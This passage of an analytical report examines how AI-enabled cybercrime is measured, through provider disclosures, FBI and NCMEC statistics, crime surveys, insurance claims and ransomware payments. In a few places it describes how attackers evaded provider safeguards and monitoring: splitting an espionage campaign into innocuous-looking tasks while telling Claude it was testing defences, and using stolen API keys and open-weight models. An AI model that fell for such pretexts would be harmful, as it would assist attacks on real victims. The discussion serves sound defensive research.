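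How many cases a company finds also depends on outside help. Anthropic gets leads from its own detection tools, its enforcement team, partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). If WhatsApp hired more investigators, OpenAI's count might well go up.

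### What the companies don't see or don't publish

Anthropic states that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Such cases are useful for warning defenders, but they don't show what the average criminal does with Claude. Companies also have their own reasons to publish or withhold cases. A dramatic case shows that a company is vigilant and its model is powerful, but also that criminals got past its safeguards. OpenAI's June 2026 report is about campaigns against the AI industry, and one of the networks had links to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI. OpenAI may have been right to publish this, but it might not have published a report on other networks with equally few readers.

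Counts can also be wrong when attackers split work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, as the attacker in Amazon's firewall case did. Each provider then sees only part of the work, which may look like ordinary programming. In the firewall case, neither provider would have known from its own logs that 600 devices were involved. The providers' combined totals would count such an operation twice if both noticed it and not at all if neither did. A single provider can also miss the connection between tasks. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers broke the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate and told Claude that it was testing defences.

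Many attackers now also steal the keys that companies use to access AI models, so the attackers' activity appears in the logs as the victim's. Anthropic describes a French-speaking political activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys in the spring of 2026, targeting 42 organisations and breaking into at least 14. Such a campaign could be among the most harmful of the year and still add nothing to Anthropic's count of banned criminals' accounts.

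Open-weight models have downloadable weights, so people can run them on their own machines. AI companies have no logs of that use.

### Will attackers leave the monitored services?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that providers' logs will become less informative over the next few years. It predicts that attackers will probably leave hosted models if downloadable models become about as cost-effective for their purposes, if safeguards on hosted models become too strict to work around, or if most attacks turn out not to need the best models.

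The best downloadable models were about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated a longer gap for cybersecurity. If the cyber gap was about the same earlier in the year, then by about April 2026 downloadable models would have matched the best closed models of September 2025, when Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. Since then, a state group with good engineers and enough hardware could probably have run a similar campaign on its own machines, and Anthropic would never have known. The April date is rough because benchmark scores don't capture everything that matters in a real attack.

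The third condition may therefore matter more than the size of the gap. Attackers only need downloadable models to be good enough for the job, not as good as the newest closed ones. The cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report all used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Its safeguards on those models may have worked, the attackers may not have needed the extra capability, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

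So far, attackers don't seem to be leaving hosted models in large numbers. Walton told Axios in July 2026 that they were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because downloadable models take considerable technical skill and computing power to run. Attackers with stolen keys can also use hosted models for free. Some criminals clearly want the best model they can get. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, partly to try to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and failed. The Chinese networks in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT, although OpenAI had earlier found that a Chinese strategy for such operations emphasised locally run models.

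This evidence also has a gap, since we are least likely to hear about attackers who have already left the providers' services. They are probably also more capable, with the skills to run a model themselves and the most to lose if a provider reads their plans. If so, the logs will increasingly show careless and unskilled attackers, and the risk scores in a study like that of Guru and colleagues could fall while the worst attacks get worse.

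The totals could mislead in the same way. Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI this year, 80% of them on hosted models, and providers catch and ban half of those, or 400. Next year 1,500 attackers use AI, but only 40% are on hosted models, and providers catch and ban 60% of those, or 360. Bans have fallen by 10% while the number of attackers using AI has risen by half. A provider that looked only at its own records could easily take the fall as proof that its safeguards were working.

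## What can crime reports and victim surveys tell us?

Victims know more than AI companies do about what a crime cost, and some of them tell the police. In the United States, they can file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the center's first figures for complaints labelled "AI Related". There were 22,364 of them among 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%), and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses (4.3%).

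### What the FBI's AI label means

A complaint qualifies for the label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts at the centre review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the type of crime, so one of them may have read the complaint. But the definition doesn't require evidence that the criminals used AI.

| Crime type | Complaints | Labelled AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
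|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |

(The FBI's full breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 labelled complaints, though it covers 89% of their losses. The breakdown of all complaints also falls short of its total.)

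The 0.4% in the ransomware row is hard to reconcile with Semperis' survey, in which 84% of ransomware attacks supposedly involved AI. The two cover different victims, but that can't explain such a large difference. Semperis asked its respondents about ransomware and AI, while somebody who files a complaint may have no reason to mention AI.

The FBI's figure may be too low because victims often can't tell that a criminal used AI. The FBI itself notes that AI-labelled investment fraud cost $632 million while all investment fraud cost over $8 billion, and takes this gap as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The conclusion may be right, but the gap doesn't support it, because we'd see the same gap if criminals had used AI only in the cases that victims labelled.

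The $893 million in AI-labelled losses may also be too high, because a complaint can mention AI when AI played no part in the crime. Somebody who put $50,000 into a fake AI trading fund would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the criminals wrote every message and built the website without it. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-labelled losses, so complaints like this could inflate the total a lot. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the total "a floor, not a ceiling", but it would be a floor only if AI had played a part in nearly all of those losses.

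The average reported loss in AI-labelled complaints is about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. This is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more lucrative, because most of the difference comes from the large share of investment fraud among AI-labelled complaints. Losses from investment fraud are high with or without AI. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 for AI-labelled complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

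The $893 million isn't a measure of uplift either. If criminals used AI in every labelled case, but four fifths of the money would have gone to scammers anyway, the uplift from those cases would be about $179 million. It could be close to the full $893 million if, as the FBI describes, AI lets scammers hold thousands of conversations they would otherwise have had no time for. The complaints don't contain the information needed to choose between these estimates.

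The FBI has no AI figures for earlier years, so there is no trend yet. If the number rises next year, one reason may be that more people have learned to suspect AI. The FBI could estimate how often complaints are mislabeled by having investigators closely examine random samples of complaints with and without the AI label. A similar check of a different American count produced surprising results.

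### One company and a million reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the American clearinghouse for reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. Technology companies must by law report such material when they become aware of it, and the reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI". NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

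More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Amazon had been scanning material from the public web before using it to train AI models. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, and that the company had deliberately set the scan to flag too much rather than too little (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, The Star, 2026). Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 reports from the scan, and they confirmed 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives.

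By then the number had been in public use for months. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to a July 2025 New York Times article with a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". The article gave a figure of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article. Companies ticked the same box for an image made with AI, a user's attempt to make one, and an old image found in training data, so readers could not tell these apart.

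Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated material. NCMEC's later breakdown suggests this conclusion went too far. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 count is roughly 400,000, still about six times the 2024 total. About 182,000 of these reports involved people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. Another 133,000 didn't contain enough information to show how AI was used. *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (EconoTimes, November 2026) used the lower total, so news stories from different months could give two very different figures for the same year.

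The box also missed many AI-generated files. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that reported files had marked just over 11,000. The label was therefore both far too broad and far too narrow, and the FBI's label could have the same problems.

Counting the images themselves avoids some of this. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds such images and works to have them removed, identified more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF (2026)). The total rose 40%, from 4,512 to 6,310 (Pandey (2026)), in half the time, so the monthly rate nearly tripled. The foundation may have searched harder or in different places, but a company's scan of its training data can't produce this kind of rise.

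### Crimes that never reach the police

Criminologists call crime that never appears in official records the *dark figure*, and it includes most cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), the full report behind GovAI's damage estimate, collects several estimates of how much is reported. The head of the FBI's complaint centre said its 2016 complaints represented 10–12% of American victims. Britain's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate for fraud at around 14%. For businesses, the rate appears to be 10–18%.

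When so few victims report, a small change in the share who do can look like a rise in crime. Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% from 2024 to 2025. If 10% of victims complained in the first year and 11.7% in the second, that would explain the entire rise even if crime had not increased. The FBI received 2,856 complaints of phishing and spoofing from people aged 60 and over in 2023, 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Criminals may have begun to target older people far more often, but a change in how victims report or how staff classify complaints could also produce a jump like this, and we can't tell from the complaints which it was.

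Recorded losses are also incomplete. The FBI puts ransomware losses in 2025 at $32 million. That figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time and outside repair work, and some organisations report no loss at all. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover that year had direct costs of several times that amount.

*Victimisation surveys* are the usual way to estimate the dark figure. Researchers ask a random sample of people whether particular things happened to them in the past year, including things they told no one about, and scale up the answers. If they also ask who went to the police, they can estimate the reporting rate. When police records rise and the survey estimate doesn't, the most likely explanation is that victims are reporting more or the police are recording more. Police records are still better for crimes that are too rare for a survey to measure, and victim surveys can't count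 murders.

### What the survey in England and Wales found

The Crime Survey for England and Wales has asked people about crime since the early 1980s. In 2014, inspectors found that police forces were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. The forces improved their recording, and over the next five years the number of violent crimes they recorded more than doubled. The survey found no comparable increase, but anyone with only the police figures would have concluded that the country had become far more violent.

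Surveys also miss crimes, because they count only those their questions cover. For more than thirty years, the headline total left out most fraud and computer misuse, such as viruses and hacked accounts. The Office for National Statistics added questions on both to its crime survey in October 2015. The first full-year results included about 3.6 million frauds and 2 million cases of computer misuse, which raised the total from roughly 6 million crimes to nearly 12 million. Most of this crime had presumably been going on for years. The statisticians published the total with and without the new categories so that readers could still compare it with earlier years.

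Computer misuse then fell by about half in the survey's next few years, well before ChatGPT came out. Fraud fell by about 10% in the year to March 2024, the first full survey year after ChatGPT's release, and then rose by 31% to about 4.2 million cases in the year to March 2025. AI may have contributed to the rise, perhaps after a delay while criminals learned to use it, but the survey measures only how much fraud there is, so we can't use it to determine why fraud fell and then rose.

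### Surveys of firms, and America's late start

Britain also surveys its businesses about cyberattacks every year. In the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 43% of 2,180 businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that only about 16% of those affected reported a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. That is 7% of all the businesses surveyed, or about 150. Counting every business that reported a breach or attack as harmed would make the number of harmed businesses look six times as large.

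The United States has been slower, partly because its agencies don't agree on what cybercrime is. In 2022 Congress passed the Better Cybercrime Metrics Act, which required the Justice Department to add cybercrime questions to the national victimisation survey and a cybercrime category to police data. As part of this effort, the National Academies developed a classification that distinguishes crimes against machines and data from older crimes, such as fraud, that technology makes easier. These changes should eventually help separate changes in crime from changes in reporting. But the new questions can't provide a baseline from before generative AI, because the survey didn't include them then.

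### How a few answers can dominate a survey

Cybercrime that costs the victim money is fairly rare, so even a large survey finds few victims. Lukosiute and colleagues rely on a 2020 survey in which Breen and colleagues asked roughly 10,000 American adults about six crimes. Multiplying each crime's frequency by its average loss and adding the results gives an expected loss of $49.27 per adult per year. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38.37 of this, or 78%, but only 1.08% of respondents, roughly 108 people, had lost money that way. Most of the estimate therefore depends on what those people remembered. About five respondents were victims of overpayment scams.

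Suppose one of the 108 had lost $5,000 but typed $500,000. That would add $49.50 to the average across all 10,000 respondents and double the estimate for the whole country. Researchers can check or cap extreme answers, but a few victims do lose enormous sums, and removing their answers would make the estimate too low. The British business survey has a similar problem. It had cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, a category that ranges from 250 employees to more than 100,000. The average may depend heavily on whether the sample includes one of the very largest.

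Respondents also don't always know what they are reporting. A woman who finds a strange payment on her card statement can say how much is missing, but probably not whether the thief got the card number from a hacked shop, a fake website or a dishonest waiter. Some victims report the full loss although their bank later refunds it. Others don't know that they are victims. Lukosiute and colleagues mention a Chinese state campaign that stayed inside some networks for up to five years before anyone noticed. Until then, those organisations could honestly have told a survey that they hadn't been attacked.

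### How GovAI got to $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs and built their own from three sources, two of which are the surveys above. For businesses, they start with the share that had a breach, the share of those with a bad outcome, and the average cost of the worst incident:

> 43% × 16% × £8,260 × 1.28 dollars per pound ≈ $727 per business

Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to allow for a firm's other incidents, by 1.43 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The result is about $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion. The factor of 3 is a judgement. If the worst incident were a firm's only cost, the total would be $60 billion, and if all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an affected firm were equally costly, it would be $1.2 trillion. They reasonably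 think the true figure is closer to the low end, since the worst incident probably accounts for much of a year's damage.

For individuals, they adjust the $49 for inflation and then divide by the share of cybercrime that the six crimes represent:

> $49.27 × 1.25 ÷ 30% × 267 million adults × 3.8 ≈ $208 billion

The last factor scales the U.S. estimate up to the world. The 30% is the six crimes' share of complaints to the FBI in 2019. By 2024 that share had fallen to 14%, as investment fraud and other crimes grew. Lukosiute and colleagues list the 14% among their inputs but use the 30% in the calculation. Using 14% instead would bring individual losses to about $450 billion and the total to about $750 billion.

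The third part is spending on defence. Three market research firms put the world's cybersecurity spending in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues use a figure of about $200 billion and assume that half of it pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes. That leaves $100 billion to add, which brings the total to about $500 billion.

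Their 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion is wide, but most of the alternatives are worse. Braue (2025), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, repeats a prediction by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion in 2025, about 21 times GovAI's figure. A 2018 study by the think tank RAND put the cost as high as $22.5 trillion, about a fifth of the world's output. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that two of RAND's three models leave out how likely an attack is and add up what attackers could destroy. One of the two counts everything a company owns, such as the cornfield in RAND's own example, as exposed.

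Complaints to the FBI provide a rough check. Multiplying the $16.6 billion in losses reported for 2024 by 10 to account for unreported crime and by 3.8 to include the rest of the world gives about $630 billion. If victims reported 90% of losses instead of 10%, the total would be $70 billion. Both figures leave out the costs of defence and repair, so they aren't directly comparable with the $500 billion, but they suggest that its order of magnitude is plausible.

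### Could a survey detect a 20% rise?

If another team using different surveys and assumptions estimated $600 billion next year, 20% above GovAI's central estimate, we couldn't conclude that costs had risen. Replacing 30% with 14% in the calculation for individuals changes the total by more than $200 billion, which is over twice the gap between the two estimates. The second team could just as easily report $400 billion in a year when costs had risen.

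If the same people repeat the same survey with the same assumptions, they can measure a change much more precisely than a level, provided that the errors stay the same. Most of the uncertainty in the $500 billion comes from multipliers such as the 3 for additional incidents and the 32 for the rest of the world. If these multipliers together double the estimate, they will double it in both years. The estimates might then be $500 billion and $600 billion when the truth is $250 billion and $300 billion, but the estimated rise of 20% would still be correct.

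Chance differences between samples don't cancel out in this way. A 20% rise in bank and card fraud would increase the number of victims in a survey of 10,000 people from about 108 to 130. Two surveys of that size would differ by that much about one time in seven even if nothing had changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual standard of evidence, researchers would need to question about 39,000 people each year. Bad outcomes are more common among businesses, so researchers would need to question only about 5,800 of them a year, but the British survey questioned 2,180. Detecting a 20% rise in losses, rather than in the number of victims, would take far larger samples, because a few extreme losses can swing the average from year to year.

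Keeping the questions fixed also has a drawback, because criminals change what they do. A survey that asked only about Breen and colleagues' six crimes every year would have missed most of the growth in cryptocurrency investment scams, which in 2025 caused more reported losses than any other crime in the FBI's data. The best remedy is probably to ask new questions alongside the old ones and publish the total with and without them, as the British statisticians did when they added fraud.

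## What can insurance claims and ransom payments tell us?

An insurer knows how many policies it has sold, so it can turn its claims into a rate, which readers of Fortinet's scan totals can't do. It also has to pay for the losses, so it has good reason to check their size and cause. If the furniture importer has cyber insurance, somebody will add up the stolen money, lost sales and repair bills, and will probably hire investigators to find out how the criminals got in.

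*Claim frequency* is the number of claims per policy per year, and *claim severity* is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying them gives the average loss per policy. The insurer Coalition, which covers more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, had a claim frequency of 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). The average claim cost $116,000, so the average loss was about $1,790 per policy. Coalition (2026) reports that frequency rose by 3% and severity fell by 19%, so the loss per policy fell by about 17%.

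### Frequency and severity in 2025 and 2026

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) and Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) allow the same calculation:

| Insurer and customers | Frequency, change from 2024 | Severity in 2025 | Change in severity | Change in loss per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, all | +3% | $116,000 | −19% | −17% |
| At-Bay, all | +7% | $221,000 | +2% | +9% |
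| Chubb, small US firms | +15% | $142,000 | −34% | −24% |
| Chubb, mid-sized US firms | −13% | $759,000 | +23% | +6% |
| Chubb, large US firms | −34% | $4.4 million | +100% | +31% |

In every row except At-Bay's, frequency and severity moved in opposite directions, so a headline about only one would have been misleading. Location also matters, since frequency rose by 86% among Chubb's small customers in Europe and the UK.

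The insurers' figures also differ for particular crimes. Coalition's claims for fraudulent money transfers became 18% less frequent and 14% cheaper on average. At-Bay's financial fraud claims, a similar but not identical category, became about 1% more frequent and 21% more expensive. Ransomware claims cost an average of $269,000 at Coalition and $508,000 at At-Bay.

Some of the growth in claims came from lawsuits rather than attacks. At-Bay's fastest-growing category in 2025 was third-party liability, up 70%, and about a third of those claims arose from a California privacy law used to sue companies over tracking tools on their websites. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for the rise in its claim frequency, from 33.7 claims per 100 policies in the first half of 2025 to 45.9 a year later. (Resilience insures much larger companies than Coalition, which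 may explain some of the difference in their rates.) A company can be sued over a tracking tool without having been attacked, so we have to remove such claims before using frequency to measure attacks.

### What insurers say about AI

No insurer seems to publish claims sorted by whether the attacker used AI. Allianz may come closest. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Allianz is building a system for coding AI claims, with a category for "AI-accelerated" losses such as deepfake fraud and automated attacks. AI isn't currently among the top 20 causes in the claims data, and Allianz says most insurers aren't set up to track it. Allianz's evidence about AI-assisted crime includes the FBI's $893 million and CrowdStrike's 89%, neither of which comes from claims.

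The new code would be an improvement because investigators would apply it to verified losses, but it would still measure how often attackers use AI, not how much harm AI adds.

Resilience writes that no losses in its portfolio "can be attributed to AI", but also that AI has made fraud more convincing. One of its cases fits the second statement: criminals imitated the voices of a chief executive and a lawyer to persuade a finance chief to wire money. AI was clearly involved, but Resilience recovered the full amount, so there was no lasting loss to include in a claims total.

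Its main evidence that deception is getting worse is that social engineering, the tricking of people, accounted for 17.7% of losses in the first half of 2024 and 85.3% in the first half of 2026. But total losses fell a lot in the same period. Multiplying Resilience's claim frequency, the share of claims that led to a loss and the average size of those losses gives the total per 100 policies:

| Half-year | All losses per 100 policies | Social engineering's share | Social engineering losses per 100 policies |
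|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $2.64m | 17.7% | $0.47m |
| Second half of 2024 | $2.52m | 41.3% | $1.04m |
| First half of 2025 | $1.93m | 46.9% | $0.90m |
| Second half of 2025 | $1.22m | 75.2% | $0.92m |
| First half of 2026 | $0.73m | 85.3% | $0.63m |

Social engineering losses rose by about a third over the two years but have fallen since the second half of 2024. Their share of total losses grew nearly fivefold, mostly because losses from attacks on suppliers, which had made up 81.5%, almost disappeared. The latest figures will rise as claims mature, so the recent fall may not last.

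At-Bay attributes the "continued growth" of financial fraud to generative AI. Its index of fraud frequency rose from 100 in 2021 to 140 in 2022, 155 in 2023, 156 in 2024 and 158 in 2025. The largest rise came in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. AI models improved from 2023 to 2025, but fraud frequency rose by only 2%. The growth in average losses fits At-Bay's explanation better. However, Coalition's transfer fraud losses fell in 2025, even though criminals attacking its customers could use the same models.

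*AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) makes a stronger case. Coalition's overall claim frequency was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025, but claims for email compromise, in which a criminal gets into somebody's inbox, rose by 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods points out that AI can now do much of the work that criminals used to do by hand in these attacks. That makes email compromise a sensible place to look for any effect of AI on claims. But EvilTokens, the AI-enabled criminal service he gives as an example, appeared in February 2026, after the rise had begun.

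Email compromise claims are also cheap, at $27,000 each for Coalition in 2025. They made up about 31% of its claims that year but only about 7% of its losses, so a 30% rise in them would increase its total losses by roughly 2%. The true effect could be larger, because about half of transfer fraud claims start with a compromised inbox.

The most dramatic numbers come from the insurance broker Marsh, whose clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Marsh's Meredith Schnur said AI could be credited with "a significant number of these", but she described no method for deciding which ones. She also said companies were taking longer to contain attacks. Two fortnights are a small sample, and one break-in at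 a shared supplier could have produced dozens of the October reports.

All these companies have something to sell, and fear of AI brings in insurance customers. The research firm GlobalData expects cyber premiums to grow by 10% in 2027. At-Bay and Coalition also sell security services, and At-Bay repeatedly notes in its report how well customers of its monitoring service fared. Resilience plays down AI-run attacks, but its advice to clients also fits what it sells. I expect the claims counts to be more reliable than the explanations, because an insurer that miscounts its own claims will misprice its policies.

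### Which losses reach the data?

Companies that buy cyber insurance aren't a random sample. They may be more worried about attacks or better run, or their customers may insist on insurance. Insurers then check applicants' security and turn some away. Coalition has said its policyholders had 73% fewer claims than the industry average (Actuarial Post's *Cyber claims report finds Ransomware stable but still costly*). The difference may come from Coalition protecting its customers well, choosing them carefully, or both.

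Stricter checks on applicants can reduce an insurer's claims per policy even if criminals attack exactly as much as before. Suppose an insurer starts to reject the riskiest tenth of its applicants, who would have made a third of the claims. The other nine tenths make the remaining two thirds, so claims per policy fall by 26%. A price cut that attracts careless companies could raise claims per policy in the same way.

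Deductibles, the part of a loss that customers pay themselves, hide small crimes. If AI mainly helped criminals steal $5,000 at a time from thousands of shops, claims on policies with a $10,000 deductible would show almost none of it. Policy limits cap what insurers pay for the largest losses. At-Bay's biggest payment for lost business in 2025 was $5 million because that was the customer's limit, and At-Bay thinks the real cost was probably much higher. Chubb reports that limits have come down since 2021, which reduces what insurers pay for very large losses without reducing the harm.

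Policy wording can affect how often claims are recorded as involving AI. Chubb warns customers to look carefully at policies that add, cap or narrow cover for AI incidents. If a policy excludes fraud committed with AI, the insurer has a reason to look for AI, and the victim has a reason not to mention it. A policy that pays extra for AI fraud reverses these incentives. Two insurers could therefore record very different shares of AI-enabled claims from identical attacks.

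Many claims also arrive late. NetDiligence (2025), a company that pools insurers' data, added more than 1,100 claims from 2022 and 2023 that it had only just identified. At-Bay found that 6% of ransomware claims from 2023 and 2024 led to a class action, often long after the victim had recovered. Insurers can estimate what recent claims will finally cost, as At-Bay does, but they base the estimate on how past claims developed. If AI changes how quickly victims notice an attack or how often they get sued, the estimate will be wrong at first.

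Pooling many insurers' data would reduce the effect of any one insurer's choice of customers. NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) explains that American regulators already collect insurers' claims, losses and policies in force, though they changed the reporting form for 2024. But even complete data would leave out companies without a policy.

### How large an effect could an insurer detect?

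Suppose an insurer with 100,000 policies receives 1,500 claims in one year and 1,800 in the next, a rise of 20%. If claims are independent, the *standard error* of the difference, roughly the size of the gap that chance typically produces, is the square root of 1,500 + 1,800, or about 57. The gap of 300 is more than five times that, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

If claims rose 20%, an insurer with 5,000 policies would see 90 claims instead of 75. The standard error of that difference is about 13, so the increase could easily be chance. Even at Coalition's size, a 3% rise means only about 45 more claims, which is less than one standard error.

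But real claims aren't independent. One criminal group, Akira, was behind more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, mostly through a campaign against one manufacturer's devices. If claims came in batches of ten, the standard error would be about three times as large, and the big insurer's 20% rise would be only 1.6 standard errors.

Changes in severity are much harder to detect because cyber losses have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total. Extortion accounted for 5.8% of Resilience's claims in the first half of 2026 but 73% of its losses. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that 0.7% of smaller companies' claims cost $5 million or more, compared with 24% of claims from companies with at least $2 billion in revenue.

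Statisticians often describe such losses with a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Suppose the standard deviation of the logarithms is 2. The average loss is then about seven times the median, and the costliest 1% of claims make up 37% of the total. The costliest 5.8% make up about two thirds, so this tail is no heavier than Resilience's. For 1,500 claims, the standard error of the average, as a share of the average, is:

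> √(e⁴ − 1) ÷ √1,500 ≈ 7.3 ÷ 38.7 ≈ 19%

That is for one year. A comparison between two years has a standard error of about 27%, so we couldn't tell a 20% rise in the average loss from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the insurer would need roughly 26,000 claims a year, or about 1.7 million policies. Coalition's 19% fall in severity could also be chance if its losses vary this much. Policy limits make insurers' averages steadier than this, but only by leaving out part of the largest losses.

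The size of a typical claim is easier to measure. If every loss rose by 20%, the average logarithm of the losses would rise by 0.18, which is about 2.5 standard errors with 1,500 claims a year. Insurers could publish this average at little cost. It would rise detectably if AI made ordinary frauds a bit more expensive, but it would hardly move if AI made only the ten worst attacks worse.

Detecting a change also doesn't identify its cause. At-Bay's ransomware frequency jumped by 53% in the second half of 2025, and At-Bay attributes the jump to the Akira group. A reader who didn't know which group and devices were involved could easily have attributed the whole rise to AI. AI may have helped Akira, but we can't infer much about that from the timing of the jump.

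### Do ransoms rise and fall with the number of victims?

Many ransomware groups run *leak sites*, where they name victims and threaten to publish their data. Resilience cites the security firm Check Point, which counted 2,122 new victims across more than 70 such sites in the first quarter of 2026. These counts are public and quick to collect, but criminals decide what goes into them, and some listings are bluffs. Resilience describes a similar bluff on a criminal forum, where somebody claimed to have broken into an online retailer's customer database, but investigators found no such break-in.

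Ransomware groups mostly list victims who haven't paid, so listings can rise because fewer victims pay. Suppose criminals attack 1,000 companies in each of two years and list every company that refuses to pay. If 40% pay in the first year and 20% in the second, listings rise from 600 to 800. The number of attacks hasn't changed, and if the average ransom stays the same, the criminals' income has halved.

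Analysts can estimate ransomware groups' income because many cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger. Once analysts know an address belongs to a ransomware group, they can add up the payments sent to that address. The totals are usually too low at first and rise as analysts identify more addresses. The tracing company Chainalysis initially estimated that payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, but leak sites named more victims in 2024 than in any earlier year.

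The share of victims who pay is less certain than one might expect:

| Source | Victims covered | Share paying | Year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Policyholders hit in 2025 | 14% | 44% |
| S-RM, a firm that helps victims respond | Its cases in 2025 | 24% | 14% |
| At-Bay | Policyholders who received a demand in 2025 | 32% | About the same |
| Sophos | Surveyed victims whose data criminals encrypted | 48% | 49% |

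(S-RM's figures come from a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Coalition may have calculated its 44% differently from its 14%.)

The share fell sharply in one source, rose in another and barely changed in the other two. Insured companies can call an experienced negotiator, while a company that hires S-RM may already be in serious trouble. A single source's trend could therefore reflect a change in its clients more than a change in ransomware.

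Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 2,158 victims in 17 countries about the previous twelve months. The median ransom payment fell from $1 million to $769,000, while the average cost of recovery, excluding the ransom, rose 11% to $1.7 million.

Sophos also reports that the median recovery cost stayed at exactly $375,000, the midpoint of the $250,000 to $500,000 answer option. About 51% of victims chose that option or a lower one, so costs could have risen noticeably without moving the median, and a further shift of one or two percentage points to higher options would have doubled it to $750,000.

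The average seems to be calculated from the same midpoints, because placing every answer in the middle of its range gives almost exactly $1.7 million. Half of that average comes from the 10% of victims who chose the two highest ranges. Moving just 4% of victims from the $1–5 million range to the $5–10 million range would explain the whole 11% rise. The rise is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably not chance, but Sophos surveyed different companies each year, and the mix may have changed.

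Ransom payments can fall while recovery costs rise, because a company that refuses to pay may have to rebuild its systems and lose sales while it does so. The share of victims who restored data from backups rose from 54% to 66%, which probably reduced criminals' income but didn't make recovery free. A ransom also only transfers money to the criminals, while lost production and repair work are losses that nobody gains from.

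AI could therefore add a lot of harm without making criminals much richer. Suppose that without AI, criminals would attack 1,000 companies, 30% would pay an average ransom of $400,000, and each victim would spend $1.5 million on recovery. With AI, they also attack 1,000 small firms, 20% of which pay an average of $50,000, and each of these firms spends $200,000 on recovery. The number of victims doubles, but criminals' income rises by only 8%, from $120 million to $130 million, and recovery costs rise by 13%, from $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion. Counting victims would greatly overstate the added harm, and adding up ransom payments on the blockchain would capture only $10 million of it.

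The same pattern could arise without AI, for example if criminals shared their tools more widely or large companies improved their defences. A drop in income also does not rule out uplift.

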